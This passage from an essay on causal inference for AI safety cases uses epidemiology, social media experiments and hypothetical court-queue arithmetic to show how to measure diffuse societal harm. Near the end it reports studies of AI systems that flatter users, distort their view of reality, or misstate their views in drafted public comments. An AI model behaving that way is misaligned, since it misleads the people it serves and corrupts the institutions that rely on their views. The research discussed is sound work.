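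Joseph Berkson, another critic, argued that the non-smokers who joined these studies might have been unusually healthy. If so, their advantage should have faded over the years. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that the association instead grew stronger. He reads Cornfield's article as an informal use of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each observation is under one hypothesis and under its rival. Even if no single observation is decisive, three independent ones that are each four times as probable if smoking causes cancer would together multiply the odds that it does by 64.

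### Small effects have less protection

Cornfield's argument worked because the relative risk was so large. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned the idea into a number called the E-value in 2017, as *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes. It is the smallest relative risk that a confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the whole association:

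E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calculates an E-value of about 21 for an American study with a relative risk of 10.73. For a relative risk of 1.1, the E-value is only 1.43, and many ordinary differences between two groups are at least that strong.

Suppose a study compares courts in counties with many users of the drafting assistant to courts in counties with few. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are short of judges, and a shortage makes late decisions 1.5 times as common, then by Cornfield's formula late decisions will be 1.3/1.15, or about 1.13, times as common in the first group even if the assistant has no effect. A developer could therefore reasonably object that a shortage of judges might explain a 10% increase. Critics could also challenge a finding of no increase, because the courts with many users might have had more judges, which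 would hide any delays the assistant caused.

Researchers can adjust for a shortage of judges if they have measured it, but not for differences they haven't thought of. When the effect is small, they also can't rely on a gap as large as the ninefold one. They therefore have to rely more on the other evidence.

### What remains of Bradford Hill's list

In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) set out nine aspects of an association to study before deciding that it is causal. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticises teachers for often presenting them as a checklist. Hill said that none of the nine could prove or disprove a cause, and that none was indispensable. He thought the question was whether any other explanation fitted the facts equally well or better.

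| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | An AI tool and a court |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Average smokers have nine to ten times the risk | Usually weak, so confounding is a serious rival |
| Consistency | 29 studies looking back and 7 looking forward agree | Useful if the studies have different weaknesses |
| Specificity | The excess is far larger for lung cancer than for most diseases | Fails, because courts slow down for many reasons |
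| Timing | People smoke for decades before they fall ill | Useful, especially for ruling a cause out |
| Dose and response | Risk rises with the number of cigarettes | Useful, but spare capacity can hide it |
| Plausibility | Tobacco tar causes cancer in animals | Weak, because people can tell a plausible story either way |
| Coherence | Cancer increased after smoking spread | Weak when many other things changed in the same years |
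| Experiment | Risk falls after people stop | Strong where someone can withdraw the tool |
| Analogy | Other inhaled substances cause lung cancer | Suggests what to study, but proves little |

**Specificity** fails for societal harm. Bradford Hill's best example of it was a nickel refinery in South Wales, where the link between the work and cancer was so narrow that it needed no experiment to support it. The refinery had about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national rates, one would have died of lung cancer and less than one of sinus cancer. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and the extra cancers occurred only among men in the chemical processes. No worker who joined after the refinery changed its methods in 1923 developed nasal cancer.

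AI's harms to courts would not be distinctive, because delays and bad judgments had many causes before AI existed, and one assistant could affect filings, settlements and lawyers' fees at once. If we required a cause to have one specific effect, we would miss nearly every broad social cause. Bradford Hill himself warned against relying too much on specificity, because infected milk had spread diseases as different as tuberculosis, typhoid and scarlet fever.

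Timing can refute a claim more easily than it can support one. If a queue began to grow two years before the assistant went on sale, something else started it. If the queue grew after the release, the cause could be a cut in the number of judges that same month. Slow courts may also lead people to use the assistant, for example because lawyers turn away small claims that will take years. Researchers therefore need to know when each court's users began using the assistant, not just when the company released it.

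**Dose and response** provide a further test. If AI-drafted filings lengthen waits, waits should grow more in courts that receive more of these filings per judge, at least once the judges have no spare time. This gradient would not prove the cause, because a confounder that increases with AI use could also produce it. But it would rule out causes that produce no gradient, such as a change in the law that affected every court equally.

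Changes in the doctors' smoking habits later provided something close to an experiment. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, followed 34,440 male doctors for 20 years. Many of them cut down or stopped, and lung cancer became relatively less common among them while other cancers did not. This was weaker evidence than a trial because the men chose for themselves whether to stop, but if an unchanging gene were the cause, we would not expect the decline. A court that stopped accepting AI-drafted claims for six months could provide similar evidence.

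A plausible mechanism is less helpful for judging harm to institutions than harm to lungs. For example, AI-drafted claims might take judges more time because they are longer, or less time because they are clearer. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues more generally that some of the nine considerations depend on many assumptions about a wider system of causes, so they may offer little guidance. A safety case should therefore turn a mechanism into a testable prediction, such as that judges will spend more minutes on each AI-drafted claim than on a comparable claim drafted without AI.

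### Combining studies with different weaknesses

Bradford Hill put more weight on similar results from different kinds of study than on repetitions of the same study. He borrowed an example to explain why. Suppose researchers ask surgical patients with a perforated ulcer or a hernia whether they have recently had a crisis at home. The ulcer patients need surgery at once, even during a crisis, but the hernia patients can postpone it until the crisis is over. The researchers will find more crises among the ulcer patients even if crises never cause ulcers, and they will find the same thing every time they repeat the study.

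Triangulation means combining studies that are likely to err in different ways. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, require the main source of bias in each study to be unrelated to those in the others. They consider agreement between the results most persuasive when the biases would push them in opposite directions.

Suppose one study finds that court waits are 12% longer in counties where many people use the assistant than in counties where few do. This overstates the assistant's effect if people use it mainly where courts were already slow. A second study compares the same courts before and after the assistant's release and finds that waits grew by 4%. If those courts also hired judges during that time, the second study understates the effect. If these are the only important biases and both samples are large, the increase caused by the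 assistant is between 4% and 12%.

*Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that a meta-analysis pools similar studies. Pooling ten comparisons between counties might produce a very precise figure of 12% that is still too high, because all ten err in the same direction.

Triangulation depends on knowing which way each study is likely to err. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance. In a safety case, the author could write down each study's most likely bias and its direction before the analysis. If the studies then disagreed in a way those biases could not explain, the author would have a defeater to investigate, even if the average looked reassuring.

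### From a relative risk to a number of cases

A large relative risk helps to establish a cause, but it does not measure how much damage the cause does, because a weak cause of a common disease can kill more people than a strong cause of a rare one. In the doctors' data that Bradford Hill used, the death rate from lung cancer among the heaviest smokers was 32 times the rate among non-smokers, which was strong evidence that smoking was a cause. He used the difference between the rates, about 2.2 deaths per 1,000 men a year, to count the extra deaths.

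The attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* traces the usual formula to Levin in 1953. Let p be the share of people exposed and RR the relative risk, and set the risk without exposure at 1. The average risk in the whole population is then 1 + p(RR − 1), of which p(RR − 1) is excess. The attributable fraction is the excess divided by the total:

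p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If 80% of men smoke and smokers have ten times the risk of lung cancer, smoking accounts for 7.2/8.2, or 88%, of cases among men. The Surgeon General's committee likewise put the share of male lung cancer associated with cigarettes at about 90%. If 80% of people use a product that raises the risk of some harm by only 10%, the product accounts for 0.08/1.08, or about 7%, of cases. A product that multiplied the risk by ten but reached only 1% of people would account for a similar share, about 8%.

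Even 7% can be a large number of cases. If 4% of 100,000 default judgments would have major defects without AI, that is 4,000 defective judgments. If creditors prepare 80,000 of the claims with a tool that makes such defects 10% more common, the total rises to 4,320. Creditors used the tool in 3,520 of those, and the tool caused 320 of them, or about one in eleven, but nobody could identify which debtors those 320 were.

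Confounding can make such an estimate badly wrong. Suppose that half of those judgments come from overloaded courts, where 8% would be defective without the tool, and half from quiet courts, where 2% would be. The tool still raises the defect rate by only a tenth in each kind of court. Creditors use it for 95% of claims in the overloaded courts and 65% in the quiet ones, so overall use is still 80%. In a simple comparison, 6.1% of the judgments with the tool are defective and 2.75% of those without it, a relative risk of about 2.2. Putting that into Levin's formula would attribute 49% of all defects to the tool, when the correct share is about 8%.

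*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that Levin's formula is certain to be valid only when there is no confounding. The alternative is to multiply the exposed share of cases by (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk adjusted for confounders. In this example, creditors had used the tool in 90% of the defective judgments and the adjusted relative risk is 1.1, so 0.90 × 0.1/1.1 gives the correct 8%. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines how large the error in Levin's formula can be and how to correct it. Neither the alternative formula nor these corrections help if the adjusted relative risk is wrong.

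The definition also requires a realistic alternative to the exposure. If the tool disappeared, creditors would prepare their claims some other way and make other mistakes. An attributable fraction that compares claims prepared with the tool to error-free claims will be too high.

### Small risks to many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a large risk. In a town of 100,000, if 1,000 people have a 10% risk of a disease and the rest have a 1% risk, about 100 cases will come from the first group and about 990 from the second.

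*How many future dementia cases would be missed* reports that a programme aimed at people with high dementia risk scores would miss most future cases. A related study of four such scores found that 84% to 91% of cases arose among people the scores classed as at normal risk.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can achieve by restricting its heaviest users. Suppose the assistant adds 600 claims a year to the county court, and five people file 100 of these in total while 500 others file one each. Banning the five would remove the most conspicuous abuse but leave five-sixths of the extra claims.

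Rose's point depends on how risk is distributed. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that targeting high-risk people can be more efficient when most cases occur among them. If five claimants filed 500 of the 600 extra claims, the court should deal with those five first. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose also worried that when a measure applies to everyone, each person has only a small chance of benefiting but bears any side effects. A fee on every AI-drafted claim might shorten the queue, but it would keep some people with good claims out of court.

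### Moving a whole distribution

A small change in an average can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. Lead, long disputed as a petrol additive, can damage children's developing brains. Suppose it lowers every child's IQ by 5 points in a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. No doctor would notice that a child who scores 97 could have scored 102, because children's scores typically differ by much more than 5 points.

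If the scores follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of children score below 70 before the change, because 70 is (100 − 70)/15 = 2 standard deviations below the mean. Afterwards, 70 is (95 − 70)/15 = 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, and 4.8% score lower. In a population of a million children, about 25,000 more would score below 70 and may need special help. The share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

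Levin's formula applies only when people are either exposed or not, which does not fit this case. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a more general version, which takes the actual rate, subtracts the rate expected under an alternative distribution of exposure, and divides the difference by the actual rate. Here that gives (4.8 − 2.3)/4.8, so lead accounts for just over half of the children below 70.

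The number of children at the extreme depends on how the loss is distributed as well as on its average. If lead instead lowered the IQ of one child in five by 25 points and did not affect the rest, the mean would still fall by 5 points, but about 9.2% of children would score below 70.

### Why institutions differ from patients

These methods work well for diseases because researchers can study many people, and one person's smoking has little effect on a stranger's lungs. *Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* applies Rose's model to a social harm but acknowledges that people at the extreme may also influence everyone else. Institutions differ from the medical case in several other ways.

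A study may cover 100,000 court cases but only 100 courts, and a country may have only one supreme court to study. Cases from the same court are not independent, so statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each court and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between courts. With 1,000 cases in each court and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 21, so the 100,000 cases provide about as much information as fewer than 4,800 independent ones.

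They also adapt. A busy court can move judges from other work, change its rules or shorten hearings. The federal courts described earlier kept pace with far more docket entries, and someone who multiplied the extra entries by the usual time for each would have predicted delays that never appeared. But a court that keeps pace may exhaust its staff and slow down suddenly two years later, so it is easy to mistake an early lack of delays for a lack of harm.

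They have thresholds. In the simplest model of a queue, where claims arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the long-run average time from filing to decision is

1 / (C − F) months

where C is the number of claims the court can decide in a month and F is the number it receives. With C at 1,100, raising filings from 1,000 to 1,050 lengthens this time from 0.3 days to 0.6. Raising filings to 1,099 lengthens it to a month. Real cases take longer because the parties need time to prepare, but waits in a real court also rise steeply as it approaches its limit. A researcher who measured the first 50 filings and assumed that the rest would have the same effect would predict a wait of about 0.9 days at 1,099 filings. One who studied only the last few would greatly overstate the effect of the same product in a court with time to spare.

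Finally, an institution's failures can change how much people use the product. Suppose delay makes claimants use the assistant to chase their cases, so that every 10 extra filings lead to 5 more. An initial 50 extra filings then become 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, for a total of 100. If delay instead discourages people from filing, so that every 10 extra filings deter 5 others, the 50 settle at about 33. A study that counted only the first 50 would underestimate the total in the first situation and overestimate it in the second, even if it measured the assistant's direct effect correctly.

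Comparisons between individuals can miss the harm entirely. In the county court, people who draft claims with the assistant join the same queue as everyone else. If the queue adds 18 days to everyone's wait, users are no more likely than non-users to get a late decision, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. Statisticians call it interference when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome.

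Interference can also create an apparent benefit. Suppose clerks process neatly formatted claims first, so that 500 users each get a decision 10 days sooner and 500 other claimants each get one 10 days later. A study that counted only the users would find 5,000 days saved, although the total wait across all claimants had not changed. To measure effects on delay, researchers therefore have to compare whole courts rather than individual claimants. An author who has data only on individual users can report how many filings the assistant adds, but should not calculate an attributable fraction from a difference between users and non-users.

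## Finding a comparison when almost everyone is exposed

To compare whole courts, researchers need some courts that AI tools have barely reached. The spread of AI drafting in Santa Clara County suggests that such courts are becoming scarce, and any county still without AI drafting will probably be unusual in other ways too.

Courts without AI filings would supply a baseline, which is the state of an indicator before exposure or the best estimate of its state without exposure. The two can differ. For example, if a court was still clearing a pandemic backlog in 2022, its waits might have been set to shorten by 2026 without AI drafting. If they stayed the same instead, a comparison with 2022 would show no harm, even though claimants waited longer than they would have without AI drafting.

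### How a baseline shifts and then disappears

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Stocks shrank during those careers, and the next generation measured further losses from the lower level. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. Kehoe made a related mistake when he took the lead in villagers' blood as natural. A judge appointed in 2030 may likewise assume that an eight-month wait is normal.

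Records can protect against this. Patterson could estimate natural lead levels because old ice and bones had preserved them. Courts also keep their files, so an auditor can take default judgments from 2021 and from this year, shuffle them, hide the dates and check them all against the same list of defects. If the dates were visible, auditors who expect AI to have done damage might read the newer files more strictly.

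Other baselines leave no record, so someone has to measure them before people start using the tool. For example, archives can't show how well a junior lawyer in 2021 could research a point of law unaided, or how carefully a clerk read each filing.

As adoption spreads, comparisons between places also become weaker. If the harm is proportional to use, then

observed difference = (share using the tool in group A − share in group B) × effect of universal use

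When half the claimants in some counties use the assistant and none do in others, comparing the counties shows half of the full effect. Once the shares are 95% and 85%, the comparison shows a tenth. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in shares, so the later study would need 25 times as many to detect the same harm. The last people to adopt the assistant may also differ from everyone else, for example because they are older or distrust computers.

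Social media reached this point years before AI did, and researchers have tried several ways around it.

### Facebook reaches one college at a time

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in stages, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 consecutive rounds of a national survey of student health.

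Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 24% to 25% at a college that doesn't. The one-point rise at the second college estimates how much depression would have risen at the first without Facebook, so the estimated effect is two percentage points. This works only if the two colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook.

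Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression. The effect grew with longer exposure. It was also larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and took less part in campus social life.

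More selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, so if stress was already rising faster at those colleges, the estimate would be too high. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed colleges that joined at different times to follow different steady trends. They also separately compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, harshly criticizes research that draws a vertical line through a national trend to mark when a technology arrived, but counts this study among the few whose designs may support causal conclusions.

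The main advantage of the design is that a whole community was exposed at once. The survey included students who never joined Facebook but whose friends did, so the estimate also covers harm to them. However, the students reported their own health, and the Facebook they used lacked many later features. Nobody can repeat the study on today's version, because there are no longer hundreds of colleges waiting for access.

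### Paying individuals to leave

Once everyone has access to a product, researchers can create a comparison group by having some people stop using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the American presidential election. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so the two groups differed for only five weeks.

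People who left took part less in politics, mostly because they posted less and signed fewer petitions online. Those who left Facebook also knew less about recent news. But the researchers described the effects on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy as "precisely estimated and close to zero".

How close to zero an estimate is depends on what one compares it with. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization (hostility towards the other party) by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. The result was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with undoing about three years of growth. A researcher who had decided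 in advance to treat effects smaller than one year's growth as negligible would have to call the result inconclusive.

The sample was also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample, and all of them were willing to give up the platform for the money offered.

Other experiments in the same project left people on the platforms but changed what they saw. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists papers on feed algorithms, reshared posts and like-minded sources. In one experiment, researchers replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Many readers took this as good news about algorithms.

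### Switching an algorithm on is not the reverse of switching it off

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives a reason for caution. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who finished the study spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction.

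Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who started with it had no comparable effect, even though that group was about three times as large, which would have made a similar shift easier to detect.

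Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off therefore did not restore the feed they would have had without it. This could also explain why the 2020 experiments found nothing, although Facebook and X also differ in content and ownership.

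If the developer of the court assistant withdrew it for six months and filings did not fall, that result would not prove in a safety case that the assistant had never increased them. People who learned from it how to write their own claims might keep filing them. Withdrawal is still a useful experiment when the harm fades after exposure stops, as the risk of lung cancer did among doctors who gave up smoking.

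One weakness of the X experiment is that the people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and many may have used the algorithmic feed earlier, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect party allegiance or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that these deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

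A more targeted change did affect hostility between parties. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. It moved those posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, and the researchers changed their feeds only in the last seven days.

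Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. The interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or from a few months of that trend to nearly six years. That interval overlaps with the range from the Facebook study, so the two results conflict less than the labels "significant" and "null" suggest, even allowing for their different measures. Neither study establishes what would happen after a year.

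### Your own exposure and everyone else's

Longer or larger versions of these individual trials would still miss part of the harm because one person's use of the assistant can affect other people (interference). The county court has a single queue, so if 100 randomly chosen claimants lost access to the assistant, they would still wait almost exactly as long as the rest.

Let Y(a, s) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if that person uses the product and 0 if not, and s is the share of other people who use it. For a user, the full effect of the product's existence is

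Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

A trial that randomises individuals estimates the first bracket, which is the effect of a person's own use given what everyone else does. The second bracket is the effect of other people's use on someone who abstains. In the court, the first bracket is zero and the second is 18 days, so a larger trial of this kind would estimate the zero more precisely but still miss the 18-day effect.

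The two brackets can also have opposite signs. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told the students they might have to act on their answers, to give them a reason to answer honestly.

TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform while everyone else stayed. They wanted $39 if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave for money. When the choice was whether all participating students should leave together, users were willing to pay an average of $24 to make it happen. On average, Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and were willing to pay $6 in the third.

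For TikTok, the first bracket is $55 and the total is −$24, so the second bracket must be −$79. Students expected to be much worse off if they alone lacked TikTok than if nobody they knew had it. An economist who measured only the $55 would conclude that the app benefits its users. When the researchers asked why people stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The researchers repeated the exercise with map apps and found that students valued their existence, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the TikTok result.

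These prices reflect what students expected, and people can be wrong about what would make them happier. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, chose to take part in the deactivation study. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about whether it would happen probably made the estimates too mild. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) accepts that college students do not represent all users, but argues that harm to non-users probably matters in other groups too.

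The studies differ in how much of society they left unchanged.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook became available to a whole college | Other colleges and national life |
| Allcott and colleagues | One person's account, for five extra weeks | Friends' accounts, election campaigns and news coverage |
| Gauthier and colleagues | One person's feed, for seven weeks | Everyone else's feeds |
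| Piccardi and colleagues | The hostile posts one person saw, for a week | What other people wrote and saw |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Students priced a departure by the whole campus | Other campuses |

Individual trials can miss Facebook's effects on society when institutions adapt to the platform. A candidate may campaign more angrily because anger spreads on Facebook, and a newspaper may close because its advertisers have moved there. Someone who deactivates an account still hears the candidate and loses the newspaper, so the trial would show no difference. Null results are a reasonable argument against persuasion that spreads from person to person, because if Facebook does not change its users' views, they have no changed views to pass on.

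A null result from randomising individuals therefore doesn't support a claim that a product is safe for society. Allcott and colleagues note that removing Facebook for many people at once could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover. For the same reason, critics can't cite the null result as evidence of hidden harm. It can support a narrower claim, such as that five weeks of personal use did not change turnout by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

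### Randomising places and phasing the release

To measure the second bracket, researchers have to change the exposure of a whole group, which should be large enough to contain most of the interference. A school may be large enough when the interference spreads through friendships, and a county is large enough when it spreads through a court queue. For national politics, each group would have to be a whole country, and nobody can randomise enough countries.

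Suppose 30 counties join a trial of the court assistant. The researchers choose ten at random to go without it. In ten others, the developer offers it to a random 40% of the people who ask, and in the last ten to everyone who asks. If people who don't use the assistant wait an average of 200 days in the first set of counties, 203 in the second and 218 in the third, other people's use has added 3 days to their wait at partial adoption and 18 at full adoption. The jump from 3 to 18 would also be a sign that courts were running out of capacity. Within the second set, the researchers can measure the private benefit by comparing people who got the assistant with people who asked but didn't get it.

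With only thirty counties, one that loses two judges to illness could distort the result. The researchers can reduce this problem by grouping similar courts before they randomise, and by using several years of earlier records to adjust for each court's usual wait. They also need to check whether people in the counties without the assistant are using a rival product. If most of them are, the trial measures the effect of adding one more assistant, which can support a claim about this developer's contribution but not about AI in general.

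Phased release is usually easier to arrange. The developer releases the product to a few places at a time in random order, and the places still waiting serve as the comparison. Facebook's early growth happened to be phased, partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once. Developers who already release products in stages would lose little by randomizing the order, and the places that go last still get the product.

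The stages have to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the original example, the county court's wait grows by about a day and a half for each month of use. If a developer releases the assistant to six groups of courts at intervals of one month, the first group will have had it for five months when the last group gets it, and the difference in their waits will be about 7.5 days. With intervals of six months, the difference will be about 45 days, which is much easier to distinguish from ordinary variation. But a developer with competitors will resist a release that takes two and a half years, so a regulator would probably have to require the same schedule of every developer.

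If almost everyone already has access to a product, researchers can still vary how much people use it. They could offer free training or subscriptions in randomly chosen counties and compare whole counties afterwards. The evidence is weaker because the offer may raise use by only ten or twenty percentage points. This method also measures the effect of increasing use that is already high, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the first people starting to use the product.

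### Australia's under-16 rule

A law can change the exposure of a whole age group on one day, which no researcher could arrange. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children who keep accounts face no penalty. Because friends should lose their accounts together, the rule might free them from the kind of trap the students described.

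eSafety, the government's online safety regulator, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and their parents just before the rule took effect. This provides a baseline for measuring the rule's effects, but not for comparison with a childhood without social media. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 whom eSafety surveyed again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Among children who kept an account, the most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

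Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. This is very weak evidence about the effect of leaving social media, because so few children left. If giving it up completely improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and 4.4% of children did so, average wellbeing would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. eSafety likewise concludes that it cannot yet meaningfully assess whether the policy will achieve its aims, because the conditions for change are not in place.

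Some of the early changes were in what children believed about each other. Agreement that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and agreement that children without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If fear of missing out keeps children on these platforms, these changes could reduce their use later. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

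All of these compare results from before and after the rule, with no unexposed group. The children were a few months older at the second survey, which by itself would tend to increase their use, and a new school year had begun. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the rule until three months after it, and the older ones could serve as a comparison. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

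Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If the younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the ban reduced it by more than the raw figures suggest. But a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old may be in the same class and the same group chat. If the younger one leaves, the older one's experience also changes, so the over-16s are not an unaffected comparison group.

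Better comparisons may come from other countries. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among those moving towards similar laws. If their rules start on different dates, researchers can compare countries much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, provided each country surveys its children before its rule begins. The Born in Bradford research programme in England also planned to launch a large randomised study, the IRL Trial, in September 2026 (Lightfoot and Lewer, 2026, *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*).

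### What the studies of AI use compare

Research on the effects of AI is newer and has mostly studied individuals. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

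In the week-by-week results, neither voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to report slightly more loneliness and dependence and slightly less socialising. Loneliness and socialising both declined a little during the trial, but everyone had a chatbot, so the random assignment can only compare versions and can't show whether having a chatbot contributed to either change. The trial could support a claim that a voice mode is no worse than text over four weeks. It did not measure any institutions, and a month is too short for most of them to react.

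The three-week study of an overly agreeable assistant, which Li and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring reliance because it found changes in how people sought advice. But if millions of people took their quarrels to an assistant instead of to friends, mediators or lawyers, those friends and professionals would change too. A trial of individuals cannot detect this, because each participant's friends and mediators still live in a society that has hardly changed.

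In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using software that kept the text private. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

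This is a rate of potential harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and usually could not tell what a person believed beforehand or did afterwards. A few people did return to say they regretted sending a message the assistant had written. Even at one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases daily.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for such harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. They are uncertain why, since the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. The data begin about two years after ChatGPT's release, when many people already relied on such tools, so the baseline had probably already moved. The data also include no figures for the advice those people would otherwise have got from a friend or a search engine.

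One of their hypothetical examples does involve an institution. Someone who values a local forest but is short of time asks an AI assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their view. One such comment would hardly matter, but thousands might leave officials unable to tell from the comments what residents want. Researchers cannot tell from chat records whether this is happening. They would have to survey residents and compare their views with the comments that reach the planning office, ideally in several towns with different levels of AI use. Planning offices may still have comments from before 2022, but nobody can check how well those reflected residents' views unless someone surveyed the residents at the time.

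## Counting many small contributors against one limit

Suppose ten companies sell drafting assistants in the county with the growing queue, and each company's product adds five of the 50 extra claims a month. After a year, a new claimant waits 18 days longer. Each company can truthfully say that its product raised filings by half a percent and the wait by less than two days, which is too little for any affordable study to detect. It can also say that withdrawing the product would achieve little, because the other nine would still lengthen the wait by 16 days, or by the full 18 if the company's customers switched to a rival.

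A safety case for one of these products cannot show that the court is safe, however good its evidence. Someone has to add up the contributions and compare the total with a limit. Environmental assessors have been trying to do this since the 1970s. They call it cumulative effects assessment, where a cumulative effect is the combined effect of many activities, each of which may be small.

### From one sawmill to the whole river

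Suppose the sawmill on the salmon river wants to draw water. The assessor starts with the salmon, because people value them, and finds out how much water they need. Say the adults can reach their spawning grounds only if the river carries at least 4 cubic metres a second in August.

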